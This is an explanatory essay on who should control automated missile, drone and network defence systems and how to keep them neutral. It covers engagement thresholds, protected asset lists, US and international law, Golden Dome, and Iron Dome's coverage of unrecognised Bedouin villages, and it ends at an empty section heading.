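# Who should control automated defence systems, and how to keep them neutral

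## What automated defence systems do and who controls them

An automated defence system detects an attack and selects or carries out a response with little or no human decision in each case. Examples include missile and drone defences, the guns and interceptors that protect warships, and software that protects computer networks. All of these systems have little time to respond. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres arrives about five minutes after launch, and a malicious program that copies itself between machines can spread across an office network even faster. People therefore have to decide most of the response before an attack begins, by writing rules and choosing numerical settings.

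Automated defence systems give a good deal of power to people who may not be at the controls when a missile arrives. The owner holds the system, pays for it and sets its rules. The operator runs it day to day and may belong to a different organisation. Suppliers are companies that build, update or host parts of it.

### From detection to response

Suppose someone fires a single short-range ballistic missile at a port. Satellites sense the heat of the rocket motor, and radar detects the missile as it climbs above the horizon. Computers combine these detections into a track, a record of one object's position, speed and heading. Software then classifies the object by comparing its track with a library of known missiles and aircraft, predicting where it will land, and estimating the probability that it is hostile. The owner has already set an engagement threshold, the probability above which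 the system responds. Lowering the threshold lets fewer missiles through but puts more airliners at risk. Testing can measure both error rates, but the owner still has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other.

The system then assigns a defender. It works out which battery can reach the missile in time, how many interceptors that battery has left, and whether to save some for the next wave. When there are more missiles than interceptors, the system chooses what to leave undefended based on the protected list, which ranks the places, people or networks it must defend. For example, the list may rank the port high and leave out the fishing town next door.

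Next, a person, or a rule that a person approved earlier, authorises the launch. The system fires an interceptor, checks by radar whether the target has broken up, and fires again if it hasn't. Finally, the system records the sensor data, the classification, the order and the result so that investigators can reconstruct why it fired. The decision layer is the software and rules that turn sensor data into a choice of response.

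Soldiers call most of this sequence the "kill chain". *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines the chain as ending with the attack on the target. That definition excludes recording, which anyone judging the system later will depend on.

Defence against a network intrusion follows the same steps. Suppose an intruder steals a nurse's password, logs in to a hospital network at three in the morning and copies ten thousand patient files. The sensors here are logs of who signed in, what traffic moved and which programs started. Software classifies the activity by matching it to known malicious code, or by detecting that the nurse's account has never copied so many files before. It then assigns the response to whichever tool can reach the problem, such as the firewall or the system that manages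 accounts. Once a person or a rule has authorised the response, the tool locks the account or cuts the affected machine off from the network, and the logs record what happened.

A mistaken cyber response can be easier to reverse than a mistaken interceptor launch, though, because an analyst can unlock an account in the morning but nobody can undo a hit on an airliner. However, a cyber response usually affects the defender's own systems, so a mistake at the hospital may stop a ward from working while the intruder carries on elsewhere.

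Some government cyber defence tools were already blocking threats automatically ten years ago, although they are commonly described as detecting threats and alerting an analyst, who decides what to do. The second version of EINSTEIN, the US programme that monitors traffic in and out of civilian federal agencies, raised alerts, and the third added automatic blocking of known threats. Britain's Protective DNS service likewise refuses connections to internet addresses that its operators have listed as malicious. Analysts kept their role mainly for unfamiliar activity, where a wrong guess is more likely. It is much harder to establish how far agencies now let AI tools act alone on unfamiliar activity, because governments have good reasons to keep such settings secret, and the older division of work between tools and analysts may no longer hold.

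### How much a person decides

Systems differ most at the authorising step. In some, a person must approve each response before the system acts, which engineers call having a human in the loop. In others, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it, which is called having a human on the loop. Sometimes the response is over before anyone could intervene, so the last human decision was to switch the system on.

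A single system can switch between these modes. CNAS describes Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis, the Navy's equivalent for ships, as able to select and engage targets themselves under supervision and to revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area. Whether a person controls a given system therefore depends on its mode and on who may change that mode.

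The line between a veto and no involvement is also blurred, because an operator with four seconds to object and thirty tracks on the screen has a veto only in name. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, try to measure human control over cyber weapons that states deploy. They score it from 0 to 1 on five scales and combine the scores in a weighted sum. The scales cover how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict the system's actions, whether it can override them, how much time it has to intervene, and whether it can audit them afterwards. On the time scale, a system scores zero if its actions become irreversible as soon as anyone can observe them, and one if they remain reversible for hours after that.

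The weights allow a system to pass even if it leaves its operator no time to use the override. Time counts for a tenth of the total and override for three tenths, so a system with no marks for time and full marks for everything else would score 0.90. That is above the pass mark of 0.875 that Nayak and colleagues calculate for a case where the most doubtful target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian. They describe their weights as illustrative and ask for a check on each scale alongside the total. If only one test is kept, the separate check on each scale seems much the better choice.

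### Why defence was automated early

American forces began to automate air defence because people could not keep up with the attacks. CNAS traces the start to the massed kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then to the fear of atomic bombers over American cities. This led to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network that directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. SAGE took in data from radars around the edge of the country, tracked aircraft automatically, and highlighted for its operators which defences were close enough to intercept them. The operators then gave the order. Later, SAGE could also send updates directly to the firing units, with no person in between.

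The Navy started work on a smaller version for its task forces in 1956. Patriot and Aegis followed in the 1980s, with automatic modes for raids too large for operators to handle.

The risk was also easier to accept in defence. A defensive battery guards a known place, its targets come to it, and few harmless objects behave like an incoming ballistic missile. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon that the US military developed and successfully tested, instead had to find its targets. It could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any that matched its target library, but it never entered service. Pentagon leaders worried that it would attack the wrong target, a risk that grew with the area and duration of the search.

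Aircraft are a harder case than missiles because airliners share the sky with attackers. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship already carried the Aegis system, and the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. CNAS blames the overload on commanders who were facing several threats at once, and suggests that better automation might have prevented the shootdown. That may be right, but more automation in classifying aircraft would have helped only if the crew had believed its output.

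### Who holds control

At least six kinds of organisation could control an automated defence system, and in practice several usually share control. The most familiar owner is a military service, such as the US Army for Patriot or the US Navy for Aegis.

A joint command puts forces from several services under one commander. US Northern Command is responsible for defending the American homeland against missiles, while Army soldiers staff the fire-control consoles. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to gather the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operations. Creating the command requires a statute, but the memo's two signatories wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing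 powers if Congress did not act. Joint Interagency Task Force-401 already has a coordinating role in defence against drones. Any official who refuses a request to use counter-drone equipment must send the task force the reasons, according to a summary of a Pentagon memorandum in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

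People in political office usually decide whether to approve automated defence systems and leave others to operate them. Most new American autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, two of whom are civilian under secretaries appointed by the president.

Suppliers directly control automated defences more often in networks than in the air. Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for millions of websites, automatically detects and drops floods of hostile traffic for its customers. Control by independent bodies is rarer. The Spamhaus Project, a non-profit organisation, comes close by publishing lists of addresses that send spam and malicious software, which mail servers around the world use to refuse messages automatically. No armed system appears to be owned by an independent body. NATO is the best example of control by an international body. Its air and missile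 defence system links its members' radars, aircraft and batteries under the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, though the members still own most of the equipment.

### Golden Dome

The largest current project is Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025, asking for a shield that could stop any type of missile, whether launched by a great power such as Russia or China or by a smaller state such as North Korea. Gen. Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs the programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein set out two stages in September 2026. The first, due by 2028, connects existing systems and is meant to stop a narrower range of attacks than Trump's order covered. The second, due by 2035, adds technology that is not ready yet, including lasers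 and other directed-energy weapons, new sensors and new communications.

The programme may also put interceptors in orbit. Twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026. The tests are part of a competition in which the Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes. Flight tests begin in 2027.

Cost estimates differ widely. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, arrived at $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would fully carry out the order. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, so the gap alone doesn't show that either is wrong. Guetlein has replied that outside estimators don't understand the design, but the Pentagon has refused the briefings that the budget office requested, so outsiders can't tell how much of the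 gap comes from differences in scope and how much from optimism. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026, the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee has since warned that the programme may not get enough money.

Several parties already share control of Golden Dome. A president set its aim, a general manages the work, companies compete to build it, and Congress can withhold its funding. This arrangement doesn't determine who would set its protected list or its engagement threshold once it was running.

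### The law at the end of 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of war applies to them as it does to any other weapon. The Turkish broadcaster A News, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), lists the main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, and taking feasible precautions to protect them.

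The US Department of Defense adds its own rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the January 2023 version appears to be still in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. Later that September, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, citing The Washington Post, reported in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* that the revision was still under way. No replacement was public by early December.

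Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Many defensive systems are exempt from this review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage objects, not people, in local defence against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. These weapons may protect staffed installations, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. A separate exemption covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on testing and human judgment, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

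It is doubtful that a national shield would qualify for the exemption. The term "local defense" does not fit interceptors in orbit over a continent well, although the exemption does cover networked defence in which the weapon is away from the place it protects. If an operator picked every target, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review even without the exemption.

The directive does not cover cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern them.

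The central requirement of US policy, for the weapons it covers, is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the phrase "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level changes with circumstances. That is a fair point about battlefields, but the vagueness makes the requirement hard to audit. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's attempt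 to fix this in June 2026. The committee's draft would require means of intervention, records of how a system selected its targets, and a store of data on failures and near misses. It had not become law when Liang wrote that summer.

International rules are further off. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At their seventh review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, its members gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. According to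 Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and a single objection can be enough to block it because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

American policy and the Geneva talks both focus on how much of the decision a person makes. A system could satisfy any of these rules, with an attentive officer approving every launch, and still defend the president's supporters before everyone else because someone had put them first on the list of what to protect. Neutrality means applying agreed rules the same way whoever benefits, without secretly favouring the owner, a faction or a supplier. Who should own and command an automated defence system, and what arrangements would keep it neutral?

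## Deciding what the system should be neutral about

A government that asks for a neutral defence system has to say whom it should be neutral between. It might mean states, so that the system treats a launch from an ally's territory the same as one from a rival's. It might mean factions at home, so that cities that voted for the opposition are as well defended as the rest. It might mean the people under protection, with every life counting equally. Or it might want the system to follow its rules even when its owner would prefer otherwise, which is really independence from the owner.

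Counting every life equally can conflict with protecting each party's voters equally. Suppose a country has enough interceptors to defend two cities and ranks places by population alone. If the countryside votes for the opposition, most of the people left undefended will be opposition voters. With so few interceptors, no ranking can satisfy both aims, so the designer has to choose one and say which.

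### What the Red Cross distinction offers

The Red Cross has separate words for three ideas that "neutral" usually covers. In *The Fundamental Principles of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (2015), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines impartiality as helping people according to need alone, with the most urgent cases first. Neutrality means taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Independence means keeping enough autonomy to follow the principles, which may involve turning down a government's request. The ICRC considers independence necessary for the other two. According to an ICRC research guide, Jean Pictet, the principles' main architect, counted impartiality among the goals of humanitarian work, and neutrality and independence among its tools.

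Of the humanitarian principles, impartiality is the most useful for a defence system to adopt because it concerns who gets protection. Independence is useful to the extent that it keeps protection impartial. A defence system cannot be neutral in the Red Cross sense, because a battery that shoots down one side's missiles has taken a side. The principles also have limits as a model. *It's All Relative*, a legal analysis of them, concludes that they have no fixed legal content even among aid organisations, because their content depends on the source of each organisation's obligations.

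Peacekeeping is a closer model. The United Nations expects its peacekeepers to be impartial towards the parties but not neutral in carrying out their mandate, and compares them to a referee, who favours neither team but still penalises fouls. UN Today's *The UN must be impartial to the parties but not neutral* reports that Dag Hammarskjöld, the organisation's second secretary-general, similarly thought that the impartiality of his office must not become neutrality towards the law or the truth.

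A national defence system serves one side, so it can be neutral only in tasks that don't depend on which side that is: recording data, classifying objects and applying its rules. It should record a stray missile from an ally as fully as one from an enemy, and keep the record even when it embarrasses the system's owner. It should assign the same probability of hostility whenever the evidence is the same. Even in a war, it should treat an airliner from the attacker's country with the same caution as any other airliner.

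If most of the hostile tracks in a region come from one country, a track's origin is evidence of whether it is hostile, and a system that ignored it would make more mistakes. A neutral system can use origin this way as long as the records support it, but it cannot give less weight to passengers' lives because of where they come from. A designer can keep these two uses of origin apart only if the system calculates the probability that a track is hostile separately from the harm a mistake would do.

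Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a further test in an essay for Nakamoto. A mechanism is "credibly neutral" if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't discriminate for or against anyone in particular. Defence systems can only partly meet this test. An attacker who knew the engagement threshold could try to stay just below it, so some settings must remain secret, and inspectors with security clearance will have to check them on everyone else's behalf.

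### Deriving the engagement threshold

The engagement threshold is where these choices turn into a number. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, F the cost of hitting something harmless, and M the cost of missing an attack. If the system responds, it makes a mistake only when the object is harmless, so responding costs (1 − p) × F on average. If it holds fire, it makes a mistake only when the object is hostile, so holding costs p × M. Responding is the cheaper choice when

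(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If an owner thinks missing an attack is ten times as bad as hitting something harmless, then M = 10F and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. A second owner thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so M = F and the threshold is 50 per cent. The two owners have identical radars, software and data, and both see the same track, with a 20 per cent chance of being hostile. The expected loss from responding is 0.8F for either owner. The expected loss from holding is 2F for the first owner and 0.2F for the second, so the first fires and the second waits.

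The rule is standard wherever a machine sorts cases into two kinds. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for checking predicted probabilities, gives an example in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the probability threshold is 80 per cent. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal waiting-list order or outside it.

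The simple version of the rule assumes that an interceptor always works, but an interceptor may hit a slow airliner every time and a ballistic missile only half the time. Firing then prevents only half of M, and the first owner's threshold rises from 9 to about 17 per cent. A shortage of interceptors raises it further, because each one fired is unavailable for the next wave. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in five of the tracks scored at 20 per cent really are hostile. If the software scores tracks too high, the owner will fire at objects whose true probability of being hostile is below the threshold.

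### Where the costs come from

*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper for the Pentagon's joint air and missile defence organisation, derives the least costly rule for labelling an unknown aircraft. The labels run from "friend" to "hostile", with three grades of unknown in between, and in general only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement. Ralston found that the quality of the sensors determines how strongly each combination of readings points to an enemy, but the strength of evidence required depends only on the costs of error and on how common enemies are among the unknown aircraft.

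Ralston illustrated this with four invented sensors and invented costs. When nine in ten unknown aircraft were friendly, the system needed evidence 81 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend before it declared an aircraft hostile. At that threshold, it declared only 13 per cent of enemies hostile, along with 0.06 per cent of friends. When 99 in 100 were friendly, no combination of readings was strong enough, so the best rule was never to fire.

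That last result depends heavily on the values given to M and F. Suppose an aircraft doesn't answer the electronic friend-or-foe query, and an observer, a target-recognition sensor and the shared data network all identify it as hostile. Multiplying out Ralston's figures for a sky where 99 in 100 aircraft are friendly gives about a 73 per cent chance that it is an enemy. Ralston's illustrative values for M and F set the threshold at 90 per cent, so the system holds fire, but it would shoot if its owner set M = F.

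Ralston described the costs as subjective judgments by command authorities, based on factors such as the payload an attacker may carry, the vulnerability of its likely target, and the military and political consequences of hitting a friend. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* adds lost morale and trust, excessive caution afterwards, and strain on coalitions when allies are killed. These costs are real, but some of them threaten neutrality. If F includes political repercussions, an airliner from a country without allies has a lower F than an ally's airliner, and the system will fire at it on weaker evidence even though nobody wrote a rule about nationality. Ralston's model avoids this by counting neutrals and allies as friends, so mistakes about any of them have the same cost.

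M can hide a preference in the same way. If one owner sets M at 10F for a port and at F for the fishing town next door, the system will defend the port against the 20 per cent track that the two owners disagreed about, but let the same track through to the town. The number in the software would be the same whether the port had ten times as many people, which may justify the difference, or ten times as many of the president's supporters, which doesn't.

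In current American practice, military commanders largely make this judgement. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the commander of a joint force abroad appoints an area air defense commander, who has the authority to identify and engage targets and may delegate it. That officer assigns batteries such as Patriot using the joint force commander's list of assets to defend, and sets a "weapons control status" that tells crews how freely they may fire. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free greatly lowers the threshold, but nobody has to state F or M. Ralston argued for writing the costs down partly because doing so would expose such hidden assumptions.

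### Insulation or democratic accountability

The threshold and the protected list are value judgements, so someone has to make them, and people disagree about who should. One view is that politicians shouldn't, because their incentives change from week to week. A president facing an election has a strong incentive to lower the threshold after a missile gets through and to raise it after the system hits an airliner. Politicians would be even more tempted to change the protected list.

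Central banks are the usual precedent for taking such choices out of politicians' hands. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) quotes Alexander Hamilton, who wanted America's first national bank under private direction so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. The Court refused to let President Trump dismiss Governor Lisa Cook without notice and a chance to respond. It reasoned that a governor who could lose the post over any alleged misstep would vote with that in mind. It also held that the appearance of independence matters as well as independence itself. This applies to defence too, where opponents at home and rivals abroad need to believe that nobody will turn the system against them.

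The opposing view is that decisions about force belong to people whom voters can remove from office. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided the same day as Cook's case, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss at will members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. Its reasoning covers officials who exercise executive power generally. The majority argued that officials the president can't remove don't answer to the president, who then can't answer for them to the public. It cited Hamilton again, this time for his warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners, had called it vital for the court to preserve the commission's independence. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes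 that Congress had created many agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence.

The tradition of civilian control of the military supports the democratic side even more strongly. Eight former defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out 16 principles in an open letter, *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022). The first treats civilian control as part of the foundation of American democracy. The political scientist Peter Feaver has argued that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers may not override a lawful policy because they think it foolish. But the letter's second principle is that officers swear their oath to the Constitution and not to a person or an office, so civilian control gives a president no claim to personal loyalty from the people who run a missile defence. The principles are still open to debate. *Return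 to Sender?* (2023), by Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general, goes through them one at a time and finds much to clarify.

US law now rules out most of what supporters of insulation would want. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in Slaughter's case. It suggests that the court may judge future exceptions by whether they have founding-era precedents. An independent board with authority to fire missiles would do badly on that test, because the founders made the president commander in chief. Other countries' constitutions may allow more insulation.

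The analogy with central banks is weak in other ways too. A central bank publishes its decisions and anyone can look up the inflation rate, whereas a missile defence may go years without a real attack to test it. Legal protection also needs political support. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that presidents have other ways of putting pressure on the Federal Reserve, which relies on allies in Congress and the financial markets. A defence board would not have that support from the bond market.

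The democratic argument also has a weakness, because voters can't punish a choice they don't know about. If the threshold and the protected list are secret, the president can control officials through the power to dismiss them, but that power doesn't give the public any control over the president.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are mostly discussing different decisions. Congress sets the aims of even the Federal Reserve, which are stable prices and maximum employment, and the governors decide how to pursue them. The same division would suit a defence system. Elected authorities would set the ratio of M to F and the criteria for the protected list, in advance and preferably by statute. Professionals with some protection from dismissal would apply them. The ruling in Slaughter's case limits that protection in the United States, but it concerns who may be fired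 and leaves Congress able to write rules. How far Congress could bind a commander in chief on a matter like the threshold is untested.

A president may need to act quickly in a crisis, but a crisis mostly changes p. If intelligence shows an attack coming, hostile tracks become more likely and the system should respond to weaker evidence, while F and M stay the same. In Ralston's example, when the share of friendly aircraft falls from nine in ten to five in ten, the required strength of evidence falls from 81 to 9 at the same costs. A president can therefore make the system quicker to fire by supplying better information, and inspectors can later check whether that information was honest.

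### Requirements that can fail a test

An instruction to "be neutral" is too vague for any system to fail. Inspectors with the logs and a simulator could check these requirements:

1. Inspectors replay a recorded track and change only who lives beneath its path. The probability of hostility stays the same.
2. A track's national origin affects the probability only as far as past records support, and never affects F.
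3. Among tracks scored near 20 per cent, about one in five proves hostile, in every region and for every type of traffic. Simulated attacks will have to supply most of the hostile tracks.
4. A named office-holder has signed the values of F and M, and the system's decisions match them.
5. Someone who has the criteria and the figures for each place, but not its name or voting record, can reproduce the protected list.
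6. Every change to a cost, a criterion or an intelligence estimate carries a time, a name and a reason. Urgent changes to costs or criteria lapse after a fixed period, such as 72 hours, unless the authority that set the original confirms them.
7. Operators may refuse an order to depart from the rules without losing their posts, and the log keeps the order either way.

The fourth requirement is easier to check than it looks. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on applying fairness tests to working software, shows how to infer a system's real priorities from its behaviour. Inspectors collect the cases that only just triggered a response and count how many were hostile. If one in five was, the system is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, even if the signed document sets a different ratio.

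The fifth would still let a government choose criteria because of whom they favour. For instance, a government whose supporters live in the capital could rank places by their number of government buildings. Before adopting any criteria, the owner should therefore show legislators with security clearance from every party how protection would differ across regions and voters, and explain any large difference.

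## Checking how control biases the system

A government can sign fair criteria and still have a system that favours it, because its interests also enter through the software's training data, the rules for calling an object hostile, the threshold and the operators' habits. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), trace bias to the society that produces the data, the choices developers make and the way people use the finished system. They focus mainly on unjustified differences in treatment by characteristics such as race, gender and class. In a defence system, region, political loyalty and legal status also matter. Much of this bias can arise without bad intent, so inspectors will learn more by measuring its effects than by looking for someone to blame.

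### The protected list

Under American joint doctrine (Joint Publication 3-01, *Countering Air and Missile Threats*), planners draw up the protected list in two steps. They first rank everything the commander would like to protect by its criticality (how much the mission would suffer if an attack destroyed it), its vulnerability and the threat to it. They then compare this "critical asset list" with the available batteries, and the assets those batteries can cover become the "defended asset list".

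Criticality depends on the mission, and the commander's mission is usually to win a campaign. An air base will therefore outrank a village, even if far more people live in the village. This can be the right choice, since aircraft from the base may protect the village. But a national system that borrows the method also adopts the military's priorities, unless legislators define the mission differently.

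A place can also go undefended because nobody ranked it. Residents of the Negev desert in southern Israel say this happened to them.

### "Open areas" in the Negev

About 100,000 Bedouin citizens of Israel live in 35 Negev villages that the state does not recognise, according to a spokesperson for the villages' regional council quoted in New Lines Magazine's *Unrecognized and Unprotected*. Most homes are light structures that give no protection from rockets. NPR's *When rockets fall, some Israeli citizens have nowhere to hide* (2024) reports that residents can't legally build anything stronger, because the authorities treat permanent shelters as unlawful and demolish them.

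Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, saves interceptors by predicting where each rocket will land and ignoring those headed for empty ground. Its map of inhabited places therefore determines which places it protects. Before October 2023, Israeli media repeatedly reported that the map showed the unrecognised villages as "open areas" and that Iron Dome therefore did not intercept rockets heading for them.

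The question reached Israel's High Court in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, after a rocket badly wounded two sisters in one of the Bedouin villages. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, which represented the residents, reports in *State: Providing Protection for Bedouin Villages in the Negev is Not a Priority* that state officials told the court that protecting the villages was a low priority and that relatively few rockets fell there. The officials refused to say whether Iron Dome covered the villages. The court declined to intervene immediately. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court rejects petition demanding bomb shelters in southern Beduin villages* reports that it accepted the state's explanation of limited resources and a lower threat, and found no discrimination.

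The judges acknowledged that they had no data on how Iron Dome operated. ACRI's *High Court of Justice Refuses to Intervene in Lack of Protection* (2014) records that they still believed the military gave "no weight" to whether a settlement appeared on maps. They relied on the military's good faith, although a copy of the map could have settled the question.

The state's later answers are hard to reconcile:

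- In July 2015, the Justice Ministry said that the state had integrated the villages into Iron Dome's protected space, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to state* (2015).
- In June 2021, Defence Minister Benny Gantz told parliament that Iron Dome covered every "continuous cluster of buildings", including those in unrecognised villages. The lawyer Lital Piller (2025), in *פערי המיגון ביישובים הערביים*, a review of protection in Arab towns, quotes the reply.
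- In October 2023, Piller adds, the Ministry for Social Equality announced that Iron Dome now classed all the villages' land as an "inhabited area" instead of an "open area".

If the villages were inside the protected space in 2015, it is unclear why anyone needed to reclassify them in 2023. The rule about continuous clusters may have left out scattered homes, which are common there, or one of the statements may have been wrong. Outsiders would need dated copies of the map to find out.

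The death toll suggests, but doesn't prove, that Iron Dome ignored the villages. Rockets killed seven Bedouin on 7 October 2023, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Israel's State Comptroller, in *מיגון ומקלוט ברשויות המקומיות* (2026), counts at least 20 people killed by launches from the south between that day and November 2024. So Bedouin may account for about a third of those deaths, although the Negev's roughly 300,000 Bedouin are only about 3 per cent of Israel's population. However, people without shelters or solid walls would die at a higher rate even if Iron Dome protected everyone equally, and Gaza's rockets always threatened some parts of the country more than others.

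The state has a reasonable case that it did not single out the Bedouin. It also told the court to stay out of a "military decision" when towns near Gaza asked for Iron Dome batteries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Petition rejected to deploy Iron Dome near border towns*. When the court rejected the 2014 petition in 2017, it reasoned that protecting one area would expose another. That is a good argument about where to put a scarce battery, but a much weaker one for marking inhabited land as empty. Correcting the map does not itself expose another area, and the commander can still decide that another target matters more.

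Residents petitioned again in August 2024, and the court rejected the petition in January 2025. It held that the state must protect its citizens but has wide discretion over how. Officials now say that Israel intercepts missiles over the whole country. But New Lines Magazine found in 2026 that the military had given no clear answer about the unrecognised villages. Residents say that serious interception happens only around the city of Beersheba and the Nevatim air base.

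Defending one place can also endanger its neighbours. In March 2026 a large fragment of an intercepted Iranian missile fell through the roof of a home in the unrecognised village of al-Sara and broke a doctor's leg. Whoever draws up a protected list should therefore count the people where debris is likely to fall as well as those at the target.

An inspector can find omissions like the one alleged in the Negev by comparing the system's map with independent evidence of where people sleep, such as satellite images. Inhabited land that the system marks as empty is a sign of bias, especially if the people there share a legal status, an ethnicity or a political party.

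### Protecting leaders first

Golden Dome raises the opposite problem, because the people it will protect first include those who decide its priorities. According to the Arms Control Association, Guetlein said in September 2026 that the programme was prioritising defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the people who make a country's strategic decisions. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) describes deterring a strike on US leaders as a focus of the first phase.

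There is a good case for this choice. Only the president can order American nuclear retaliation, so an enemy who could kill the president and the likely successors within minutes might hope to escape it. Protecting these leaders makes such an attack less tempting, which also benefits Americans who live far from Washington. Doing so is also more achievable by 2028 than defending a continent, because the leaders work in a few places.

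The case is weakened, though, by the other protections the United States already has against decapitation. It has a legal line of succession and airborne command posts, and it keeps a designated successor away from events that gather the rest of the leadership. The shield's value is only what it adds to these protections, and the officials it protects are badly placed to judge that.

A simple test is whether the list would change if the other party won the next election. A neutral list would protect whoever holds certain offices, including the leaders of both parties in Congress and everyone in the line of succession. It might cover a president's private home while the president was working there, but would drop it when the term ended.

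### Training data and classification rules

Software that learns from past cases also learns whom the owner chose to investigate. Suppose two government offices each have 1,000 network accounts, and intruders control ten in each. Security staff distrust the first office, where many employees support the opposition, so they check half of its accounts and only a tenth of the second's. On average they find five compromised accounts in the first office and one in the second. A program trained on these findings will rate the first office five times as risky, although the true risk is the same. If staff then use the ratings to decide where to look, next year's data will seem to confirm them.

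The solution is to check a random sample of accounts in both offices, regardless of the software's scores. If the sample shows equal rates of compromise but the scores differ between the offices, the data are biased.

Missile defences learn mostly from simulated attacks, which reflect what the owner's intelligence services expect an enemy to do. Their records of harmless traffic come mainly from places where the owner's radars operate, so an ordinary flight elsewhere may look unusual to the system. Inspectors should compare error rates by region and type of aircraft, because a low overall error rate can hide a very high one for a small group.

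People write other classification rules by hand, and these can favour the organisation that wrote them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the specific threat from Iraq. The inquiry also pointed to a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

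Anti-radiation missiles threaten the battery itself, so broad criteria for identifying them made the battery's crew safer and passing pilots less safe. In this case, the pilots were from another country. This trade-off could arise without anyone intending it. An inspector could have found it before the war by replaying recordings of friendly flights and counting how many met the criteria for a hostile missile.

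### Thresholds that drift

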